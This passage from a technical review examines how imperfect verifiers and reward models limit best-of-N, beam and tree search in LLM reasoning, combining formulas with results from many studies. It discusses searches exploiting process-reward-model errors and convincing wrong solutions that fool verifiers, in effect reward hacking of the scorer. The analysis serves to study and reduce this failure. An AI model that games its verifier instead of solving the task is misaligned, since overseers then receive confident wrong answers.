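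The change came mostly from three open models, while the results for two Claude Opus models changed little. In about 60% of the false rejections, the stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that problem, but the three open models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed. The prompt may also have made the judges more likely to reject recommendations, because it included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify its claims.

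### What a shift does to a search

Suppose a verifier scores the two final answers in the price example, and an explanation simply adds to the score. The numbers are invented.

| | 48 euros (right) | 50 euros (wrong) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither explained | 0.60 | 0.45 | 48 |
| Both explained, 0.20 added to each | 0.80 | 0.65 | 48 |
| Both explained, 0.10 added to 48 and 0.40 to 50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 50 |
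| Only the wrong answer explained, 0.20 added | 0.60 | 0.65 | 50 |

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-N would still submit 48. Similarly, a change in the criterion alone should not affect the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026). But with an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the verifier rejects 50 euros without an explanation and accepts it with one. The damage from such false acceptances depends on how many wrong candidates the search produces.

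If every candidate comes with reasoning, the ranking suffers only when explanations help wrong answers more than right ones. JUPE shows no clear sign of this on average, but its judges started with a *d′* of only about 0.5, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include a loss of 0.16 with plain justifications. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning on Natural Questions clearly helped wrong answers more. Under the bell-curve assumption, GPT-4o's *d′* of 2.5 means that a random right answer would outscore a random wrong one 96% of the time, compared with about 68% at a *d′* of 0.7.

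Another risk, closer to the original worry about terse correct paths, is that candidates may differ in how much they explain. JUPE's average acceptance rates imply that a right answer would outscore a wrong one about 65% of the time if neither had an explanation, and about 55% of the time if only the wrong answer had one. These figures are rough because the calculation treats the judges' average as a single judge and compares answers to different questions.

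Cai and colleagues came closest to testing ranking, using questions about everyday scenes that each had one right and one wrong candidate answer. Adding plain justifications raised acceptance of the wrong candidates from 27.0% to 42.5%, and of the right ones from 86.3% to 96.0%. The *d′* calculated from these averages, a measure of how well right and wrong candidates are told apart, rose from 1.7 to 1.9. A search that chose between the two candidates would probably have done no worse with the explanations, but one that accepted every candidate the judge passed would have let through over 50% more wrong answers.

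## What the mathematics says about choosing by a faulty score

How much harm a verifier's errors do depends on how many candidates the search produces and how the system uses their scores. In simple cases, we can calculate the harm exactly.

### Accepting and rejecting

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct solution with probability *τ* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The system generates *N* solutions and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing and fails.

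Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The verifier rejects all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and an accepted solution is correct with probability *a*/*s*. The chance of submitting a correct solution is therefore

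(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches *a*/*s*. This limit is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise success above it. The table uses *p* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.9.

| Attempts | Coverage | Success, *f* = 0.1 | Success, *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
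| 4 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

With a single attempt, the verifier can only lower the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct solution and there is no other to submit. Iyengar found that when an AI agent made one attempt to fix each software bug, filtering the fixes through an LLM verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

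Dividing *a*/*s* through by *a* gives another form of the ceiling:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*τ*))

For a given problem, the ceiling therefore depends on the verifier only through the ratio *f*/*τ*. Leniency lowers the ceiling. A judge with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 0 has a ceiling of 0.69 at *p* = 0.3. If an explanation lowers the judge's threshold by one standard deviation, the ceiling drops to 0.46, because the judge now accepts half of the wrong answers.

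The average shift that Cai and colleagues measured with plain justifications would lower the ceiling much less, from about 0.36 to 0.35. The ceiling was already low because their judges accepted most wrong answers even when the answers came with no explanation.

A stricter threshold raises the ceiling, but the system needs more attempts to approach it. For the bug-fixing agent, Iyengar's planning method selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) treats the same trade-off more generally. It uses the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve, which shows the pairs of *τ* and *f* available at different thresholds, to work out how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

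### Why hard problems suffer most

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that a faulty verifier limits what repeated sampling can achieve. They studied programming tasks in which the verifier was a small set of tests, and used a larger set to check which accepted programs were correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

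The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the ceiling is lower on harder problems. With *τ* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, it is 0.97 for a problem the generator solves 80% of the time, but only 0.32 for one it solves 5% of the time. Using an average solve rate hides this difference. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% solve rate across 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

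Differences in difficulty also explain why solutions accepted after more attempts are less likely to be correct. In a model by Stroebl and colleagues, 58% of problems are easy, and the generator solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones, and the system submits the first solution that passes.

With these figures, a solution accepted on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. If the verifier rejects the first attempt, there is an 83% chance that the problem is hard. A solution accepted on the second attempt is wrong 42% of the time, and one accepted on the third, 58%. The system should stop after two attempts if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but should continue if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

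Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were wrong less often when a stronger model had written them. Iyengar found that wrong programs passed the tests more often when a stronger model had written them. The pass rate for wrong programs was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two studies' rates have different denominators (accepted programs and wrong programs, respectively), so both results can hold. Suppose GPT-4o solved 90% of tasks and Vicuna 10%, and the tests accepted every correct program. About 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would then be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o would have written far fewer wrong programs.

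For learned verifiers, this effect may depend largely on where the threshold is set. Iyengar compared wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. This pattern would appear if the reward models gave better-written text higher scores in general, but the experiment did not vary the writing.

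### Submitting the highest score

Best-of-N has no threshold. As *N* grows, the winner comes from further and further up the range of scores, so what matters is the share of solutions there that are correct. Let *g*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) and *g*<sub>w</sub>(*y*) be the probability densities of a score *y* among correct and wrong solutions. The share correct at that score is

*p* *g*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) / (*p* *g*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) + (1 − *p*) *g*<sub>w</sub>(*y*))

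Iyengar proves that best-of-N accuracy tends to the limit of this share at the top of the range, if there is one.

Suppose again that 30% of solutions are correct. The scores of correct solutions follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong solutions have a mean of 0. The table compares two cases, calculated from Iyengar's formulas, in which the standard deviation of the wrong solutions' scores is either 1 or 1.5.

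| | Wrong scores equally spread | Wrong scores more widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct at a score of 3 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Share correct at a score of 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy, one solution | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, best of 4 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, best of 16 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy, best of 64 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, best of 1,024 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

In the second case, four samples are better than one, 64 are no better than one, and 1,024 are much worse. Yet the two verifiers perform similarly on an ordinary benchmark. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the first scores the correct one higher 76% of the time and the second 71%.

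In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain why such averages can mislead. Best-of-N performance depends only on how accuracy varies with a solution's rank by score, and a large search selects only from the highest ranks. At *N* = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. In one of their simulations, the verifier ranked pairs correctly 82.8% of the time, but accuracy still fell in large searches.

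A small group of very convincing mistakes is enough to cause this. Suppose the verifier scores 1% of wrong solutions above every correct one, and these make up 0.7% of all solutions. A pool of 10 then has a 7% chance of containing at least one, a pool of 100 has a 50% chance, and a pool of 1,000 almost always contains one. A trial with 16 candidates would show little sign of this problem. Gui and colleagues accordingly warn against extrapolating a rising accuracy curve beyond the largest pool tested.

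### The shape of the errors

Gui and colleagues also work out what happens when the verifier's errors have the same distribution for correct and wrong solutions. The limit then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Applied to the example above, with correct solutions still 1 point ahead on average, their results are:

| Verifier's errors | Accuracy in a very large search |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 |
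| Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation | 0.64 |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's *t* | 0.30 |
| Bell curve, wider for wrong solutions | 0 |

When errors follow a bell curve, large ones become rare so fast that a correct solution's one-point advantage makes it far more likely to reach an extreme score. With Laplace errors, large ones become rare more slowly, and a correct solution is at most about 4 times as likely as a wrong one to reach an extreme score. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score comes almost entirely from a huge error, so one point hardly matters and the winner is no more likely to be correct than a random draw. Accuracy falls below that of a single attempt only in the last row, where the errors differ between correct and wrong solutions.

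Earlier work on imperfect measures of a goal reached similar conclusions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting for ever higher scores can raise the true value without limit if the errors are independent of the true value and have light enough tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when the errors follow a power law.

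We need experiments to tell whether real verifiers behave like the second case above. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six pairings, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six involved programming, and none involved mathematics, science questions or the other two tasks. This suggests that the top-scoring responses are seldom worse than average in pools of that size, but it is not evidence about pools of 1,000.

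### Does luck make a wide search harmful?

Another argument holds that a wide search fails even when the verifier's errors have the same bell curve for every candidate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider *n* candidates, of which one is correct. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and the verifier's independent errors have a standard deviation of *σ*. Each wrong candidate has its own chance of a lucky error, so the best wrong score rises with their number. On average, luck raises it by about

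*σ*√(2 log(*n* − 1))

where log is the natural logarithm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the corresponding expression as an upper bound on the expected maximum, which the true value approaches as the number of draws grows. For 99 wrong candidates, the formula gives 3.0*σ*, while the true figure is about 2.5*σ*.

The correct candidate is a single draw and gets no such lift. Dalal and colleagues therefore compare the lift with the gap Δ, and find that the two are equal when the pool contains

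*n̂* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2*σ*²)

candidates. This comes to 2.6 candidates when Δ/*σ* is 1, 8.4 when it is 2 and 91 when it is 3. They describe the bound as pessimistic, but also write that search is expected to degrade performance in larger pools.

That last step does not follow from their model. If Δ were zero, all *n* candidates would have the same chance of scoring highest, so the correct one would win with probability 1/*n*, the same as in a random draw. Raising the correct candidate's score by Δ while leaving the other scores unchanged can make it win where it would have lost, but never the reverse. With equal noise and a positive gap, taking the highest score is always at least as good as a random draw.

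Choosing by the faulty score works much better in practice than the formula suggests. With Δ/*σ* = 1, where the formula allows only 2.6 candidates, the correct one wins 34% of the time in a pool of 10, compared with 10% for a random draw. In a pool of 100, it wins 8% of the time, compared with 1%. With Δ/*σ* = 3 and the formula's maximum of 91 candidates, it wins 69% of the time. The formula gives roughly the pool size at which the correct candidate still wins about 70% of the time, not the size at which search becomes harmful.

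Accuracy falls as the pool grows from 10 to 100 only because all 90 added candidates are wrong. A real generator keeps producing correct solutions at some rate *p*. If that rate stays at 30%, accuracy rises with *N*, as in the equally spread case above.

The argument is flawed because an inflated score doesn't imply a bad choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the inflation separately, as the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. If ten candidates are equally good, the highest score will still be too high, but picking that candidate is no worse than picking any other.

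Inflation matters when the system compares the winning score with a fixed threshold. A wrong candidate whose expected score is one standard deviation below the threshold passes 16% of the time. With ten such candidates, at least one passes 82% of the time. So a search that stops at the first score above a threshold, as Koh and colleagues' web agent does, is more likely to stop at a wrong result the more wrong candidates it scores.

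Dalal and colleagues did measure worse results than single sampling when they used perplexity as the score. If those drops are real, the errors in that score must have had some other structure. The scores of wrong paths may have been systematically too high, or may have had heavier upper tails.

### A bonus for fluent mistakes

Under the fluency hypothesis, fluent wrong candidates receive such a bonus. Suppose the verifier adds *b* to the score of every wrong candidate because they all read smoothly, and adds nothing to the correct one because it is terse. The gap shrinks from Δ to Δ − *b*. The table shows the effect on a pool of eight candidates, one of them correct, when Δ = 2*σ*.

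| Bonus for wrong candidates | Remaining gap | Correct candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2*σ* | 71% |
| *σ* | *σ* | 39% |
| 2*σ* | 0 | 12.5% |
| 3*σ* | −*σ* | 2% |

A random draw would find the correct candidate 12.5% of the time, and the verifier does worse than this only when the bonus exceeds the gap. A smaller bonus removes part of the verifier's advantage over a random draw. It also reduces Dalal and colleagues' pool size, which falls from 8.4 to 2.6 with a bonus of *σ*. Their formula squares the gap, so it gives the same value for a gap of −*σ* as for a gap of *σ* and applies only while the gap is positive.

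The bonus probably differs between problems. In the price example, many wrong solutions might contain the sentence "the two changes cancel". If that sentence raises the verifier's score, it does so for all of them, and drawing more samples doesn't average the error away. Dalal and colleagues treat the errors as independent because each candidate is sampled and scored separately. This accounts for random variation between candidates, but not for a mistake that most of them share.

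A verifier could then have a positive average gap and still fail on particular problems. Suppose the bonus exceeds the gap on 20% of problems, and scoring errors otherwise follow the same bell curve for right and wrong answers. As *N* grows, best-of-N accuracy falls towards 0% on those problems and rises towards 100% on the rest, so overall accuracy approaches 80%.

A bonus for style alone is less damaging in a large best-of-N search, because correct solutions can earn it too. If the generator sometimes writes correct solutions fluently, a large enough sample will include some. If scoring errors follow the same bell curve for correct and wrong solutions, accuracy still tends to 1 as N grows, even if most correct solutions are terse. More samples therefore eventually make up for a verifier that rewards smooth writing wherever it occurs, but they make the result worse if the verifier overlooks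 certain mistakes because they are smoothly written.

More samples help with the first version only if the search finishes the correct solutions, but a tree search may drop a terse path after its first step.

### Checking the same path many times

Best-of-N scores each solution once, at the end. A tree search may score the same path after every step, and each check is another chance to drop it. Suppose a check wrongly prunes a valid path with probability *α*. The path survives one check with probability 1 − *α* and *m* checks with probability

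(1 − *α*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With a verifier error rate of 5%, a path has a 36% chance of surviving 20 checks. To keep half of these paths, the verifier would need an error rate of at most 3.4%, and to keep 90%, at most 0.5%. Over 40 rounds, the limit Snell and colleagues set for beam search, only 13% of paths survive a 5% error rate.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and shows that errors need not be equally likely at every step. If they vary, the path's survival probability is the product of its chances of surviving each step, which is never higher than the formula's result for the average error rate. If a verifier makes no mistakes at 19 steps but always rejects the 20th, its average error rate is 5% and the path never survives. A verifier that reliably gives low scores to one kind of terse step could have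 this effect while looking accurate overall.

Phua and colleagues also tested the two kinds of error on logic puzzles with 50 true-or-false variables. The search used an exact solver to check whether each partial solution could still be completed. The researchers reversed some of the solver's answers at random. In one set of runs, they reversed only answers about valid states, which caused false pruning, and in another, only answers about dead ends, which caused false acceptance.

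| Error rate | Solved, with false pruning | Survival of a single path over 20 checks | Solved, with false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 36% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 1% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | about 0% | 100% |

The search solved far more puzzles than the single-path formula predicts, because a puzzle can have several paths to a solution and the search needs only one. The formula is therefore a lower bound on success. If three valid paths survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives 20 checks at a 5% error rate is 74%. Extra paths help much less if the verifier marks down a feature that all three share, such as a terse style.

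Even a 50% rate of false acceptance did no damage, because when the search entered a dead end, a program that worked out the consequences of each choice eventually exposed a contradiction and the search went back. Phua and colleagues prove that, with no false pruning and an unlimited budget, the extra work cannot exceed the total size of the dead branches. This extra work adds up from branch to branch, whereas under false pruning the probabilities that a correct path survives each check are multiplied together.

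This result depends on something detecting the dead end. A proof checker can do that for formal proofs, but there is often no such test for reasoning in ordinary language. In the price example, no contradiction causes the search to backtrack from "the two changes cancel", so a single false acceptance makes the search fail.

In beam search, false acceptance can also cause false pruning, because each wrong path with a high score takes a place that a valid path could have had. With a beam width of four, four wrong paths that score above the only valid path push it out, even if its score is accurate.

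A search can reduce the damage from verifier errors by sometimes undoing its decisions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how small errors in step scores grow when the scores guide generation, and proposes occasionally erasing tokens the generator has written. Under the paper's model of verifier error, this backtracking provably limits the growth.

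## Measurements from best-of-N, beam search and tree search

Raising the budget of a search that uses a real verifier can fail in two ways. The extra computation may add nothing, or a method that uses less computation may do as well. Accuracy may also fall below what the same system reached with less search.

### Best-of-N with larger pools

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported that generating too many solutions can lower accuracy. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on GSM8K rose with the number of solutions per problem up to 400 and then began to fall. They suggested that larger pools carry a greater risk of "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Right answers were still common near the top of the ranking. With 3,200 solutions per problem, letting roughly the 30 highest-scoring ones vote on the answer worked best, as one would expect if a few very convincing mistakes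 reach the top of a large pool.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a plateau instead. They tested four generators of 3 to 14 billion parameters with four reward models on MATH500. With ten solutions per problem, best-of-N scored less than 5 points higher for most generators than majority voting, which submits the most common answer. For the smallest generator, best-of-N with each of the four reward models did worse than voting.

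Coverage kept rising as the pools grew, but accuracy levelled off, though it did not yet fall. In larger pools, the reward model more often switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Since accuracy stayed roughly level, it must have switched from wrong to right about as often.

With 32 solutions per question, best-of-N did worse than voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models impair performance on simple questions, but they sorted the questions in a way that made this result almost inevitable. The easiest group contains questions that the generator answered correctly at least nine times out of ten. Voting can hardly fail on those, so any verifier that makes occasional mistakes will look harmful.

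On very hard problems, a verifier can do worse than random sampling. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) examined problems on which a generator trained by reinforcement learning had failed all 16 attempts. Random sampling succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for standard verifiers. With success rates this low, a one-point gap is weak evidence that the verifiers systematically preferred wrong solutions.

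### Beam search against best-of-N

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH500, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator. They first tried a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect the PRM transferred badly because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions. They instead used a PRM trained on PaLM 2's own continuations.

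Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. As the budget approached 256 solutions, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell below best-of-N. The result depended on how often the generator could solve a problem unaided:

| Problems, by difficulty for the generator | Effect of beam search |
|---|---|
| Easiest two fifths | Accuracy fell as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not decline |
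| Next two fifths | Consistently better than best-of-N |
| Hardest fifth | Little progress with either method |

Search therefore worsened results on the easy problems and improved them on the moderately hard ones. Snell and colleagues explain the harm by saying that the verifier is mostly right on easy problems, so optimizing more strongly for its scores mainly amplifies the effect of any irrelevant features it has learned.

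The way the final answer was chosen may also have contributed. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, which works partly as a vote. Unlike best-of-N solutions, which are independent, beam-search solutions all continue from the few openings that survived the search, so a mistake in one opening can be repeated in many solutions and gain many votes.

Lookahead search, which should give more accurate scores, generally did worse than the other methods with the same compute. Looking three steps ahead counts as four times the compute, which explains part of the shortfall. Snell and colleagues also attribute some of it to the search exploiting the PRM more strongly.

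### Beam search against unguided sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage instead of the accuracy of a submitted answer, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search led unguided sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions, it had fallen behind. At 32, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 points on MATH.

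The table shows beam search's lead over unguided sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. In the last row, neither the generator nor the verifier was trained on problems of the hardest level.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
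| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Coverage favours unguided sampling because it counts a problem as solved if even one of 32 independent solutions is right, although a real system would still have to find that solution among 31 wrong ones. Beam search reduces variety by concentrating on promising paths, so it may solve fewer problems by this measure even if it raises the share of right solutions among those it keeps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, and note that coverage is the right measure when something like a proof checker can identify the correct solution.

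However, the way compute is counted favours beam search. It generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept, while unguided sampling generated one. Beam search therefore generated roughly eight times as much text to get its 20-point lead with a single solution.

Beam search's coverage still rose with the number of finished solutions, but more slowly than that of unguided sampling, so it lost its advantage. When Yu and colleagues instead kept the number of surviving paths at eight and gave the verifier more candidates to choose from, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

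To find out why searches failed, they examined runs guided by the value model, with 64 candidates and eight survivors at each step. They completed each partial path several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them. Most of these selection failures occurred at steps where few candidates were valid. In the other failed searches, the generator produced no valid path at some step.

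These figures show where the searches failed, but not that the verifier was worse than chance. Picking eight of 64 candidates at random would also lose every valid path about two thirds of the time if only three were valid. Some of the paths counted as valid were probably flawed too, as happens with Monte Carlo step labels.

The PRM's larger deficit may be partly due to its training data. It learned from the public Math-Shepherd labels, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy and incomplete, while the value model learned from the generator's own solutions.

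### Replacing the verifier with perplexity

Dalal and colleagues changed only the score, keeping the generator and the search the same. One version ranked paths by the generator's own perplexity, so text to which the generator assigned high probability ranked higher. The other used the Math-Shepherd PRM. They tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width 1, the generator writes a single path and nothing selects between steps. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

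| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Searching for predictable text gave no gain with one generator and lost 5.4 and 3.9 points with the other two. These losses are uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Searching with the PRM gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. Each gain is also uncertain on its own, but results improved with all three generators.

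This is good evidence that predictability is a poor guide to correctness, and that the PRM measured something more useful. The widest beam chose from only 16 candidates at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether the PRM's gains would continue in a larger search.

### How accurate a verifier does tree search need?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the verifier's accuracy. CodeLlama-13B wrote programs to answer database questions or GSM8K problems. A simulated verifier scored each program by comparing its result with the correct one, then reversed the score with a chosen probability. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than best-of-N. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and exceeded that of best-of-N.

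The threshold depends on how this search uses its scores. It completes each partial program several times and gives the latest step the highest score among the completions, so one false acceptance is enough to give a bad step a high score. If all five completions of a program are wrong, a verifier that is right 90% of the time will accept at least one of them 41% of the time. At 80% accuracy, this rises to 67%. Other searches tolerate more error, as in Phua and colleagues' logic puzzles.

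Real verifiers fell short of the threshold on most tasks. On Spider, a set of database questions, a single answer from CodeLlama was right 62.3% of the time. With a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy fell to 61.5% under best-of-N and 56.0% under tree search. When the verifier could also see whether each program ran and what it returned, best-of-N reached 70.3% and tree search 67.5%. That verifier picked the correct program from a pair 88.5% of the time, just below the suggested threshold.

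Chen and colleagues examined the cases where best-of-N found the right program and tree search did not. Tree search failed either because the verifier scored a wrong program above a right one or because the search ended before finding a right one. Verifier scoring errors caused 17 of 28 failures on Spider and 12 of 24 on Bird, a harder set of database questions. After a wrong partial program received a high score, tree search rarely explored alternatives. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods.

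### Tree search on 23 sets of problems

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a stronger pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM. They tested the pair on 23 sets of mathematics problems, where eight independent solutions per problem gave a coverage of 79.8%.

| Method | Average accuracy | Runs that reached an answer | Text generated, relative to best-of-8 |
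|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 98.2% | 1 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 98.2% | 1 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8% | 98.7% | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 97.8% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 52.7% | 8.0 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8 but used far more compute, so extra search had stopped helping. An unusually low score on one set of science and engineering questions pulled down the tree search average. Tree search scored 31.7% on that set, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without it, the averages would be 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8, which is almost no gain for generating 11 times as much text.

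Best-first search did real harm, mainly because nearly half the runs never reached an answer. It seldom submitted a wrong one. If unfinished runs were counted as failures, about 87% of the finished runs were right. In the price example, by contrast, a high score on a wrong path ended the search too soon.

A likely cause is that scores tend to drop as a solution gets longer and accumulates possible mistakes, so the search keeps returning to early steps. A version that favoured deeper paths finished slightly more often, in 57.1% of runs, and scored 48.1%.

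Cinquin and colleagues attribute tree search's poor performance to the PRM. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the generator can still make a mistake after a correct early step. But a search that prunes at every step has to rely on these weaker early scores, while best-of-8 can score only finished solutions.

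Keeping only the highest-scoring next step is especially risky. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that one overrated candidate is then enough to lose every valid path, while a wider beam can still keep a valid path after a few such errors. In the trial by Cinquin and colleagues, always taking the highest-scoring of six next steps gave 71.6%, and taking the highest-scoring of 20 gave 71.2%, so adding candidates per step did not help but did little, if any, harm.

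### When the search rule is at fault

A decline in accuracy does not always come from the verifier. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B and trained a value model to guide Monte Carlo tree search. They tested the search on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They then changed only the rule for choosing which steps to explore and which one to take.

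The original rule, from the game-playing program AlphaZero, runs more simulations on steps that already look good. The replacement, sequential halving, divides the simulations equally among the candidate first steps, discards the worse half, and repeats until one remains. It also adds randomness to the initial ranking.

| Search budget | GSM8K, original rule | GSM8K, new rule | Game24, original rule | Game24, new rule |
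|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the original rule lost about 3 points when the budget rose from medium to large. With the same generator and value model, the new rule kept improving. On Game24, the original rule lost 1.4 points, slightly more than the typical variation between settings.

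Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the failed searches and found that the original rule had concentrated its visits on a few steps and neglected others that might have been better, increasingly so at larger budgets. They therefore attribute the decline to the rule. The value model also contributed, since committing early does little damage if the early scores are right. But the result shows that falling accuracy at a large budget is not enough to conclude that convincing wrong paths have misled the verifier.

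### Stronger models

The generators in all these beam and tree searches were small or are now old, so the results may not carry over to current models. They could be better or worse. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes. Already in 2024, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct GSM8K program from a pair 93.8% of the time, above their threshold, but its accuracy on database questions was only about 76%. They did not run it inside a search because of the cost. However, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch.

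A verifier helped in Kwok and colleagues' best-of-N trial with GPT-5.5, a recent frontier model, but five attempts per task are far too few to reveal a decline like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also notes that accuracy need not rise steadily with the number of solutions.

### What the winning wrong paths looked like

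Connecting any of these failures to fluency requires examining the wording of the wrong paths that the search selected. Yu and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues counted errors and measured scores but did not examine that wording. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees, but to see how the search divided its visits. *From Curiosity to Caution* links the exploitation of reward models to their giving higher scores to certain formats and surface patterns, but it relies on earlier work for that claim.

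Cobbe and colleagues printed a few of the solutions their verifiers chose from pools of 100. In one problem, Jeff and Brad split $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The 6-billion-parameter verifier chose a two-sentence solution that gives Brad all $100 and Jeff $400. In another problem, the chosen solution adds up the weight of a girl's schoolbooks but leaves out two of them.

Both solutions are short and their arithmetic is correct, but they misread the question. One would expect this kind of mistake to get past a verifier that mainly checks whether a solution is consistent with itself. There are too few examples to establish that the verifier works this way, and Cobbe and colleagues selected them for variety. The examples also come from smaller pools than those in which accuracy fell.

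Snell and colleagues inspected the output of their searches and found that some solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, while others were only one or two steps long. They took both as signs that the search was exploiting the PRM.

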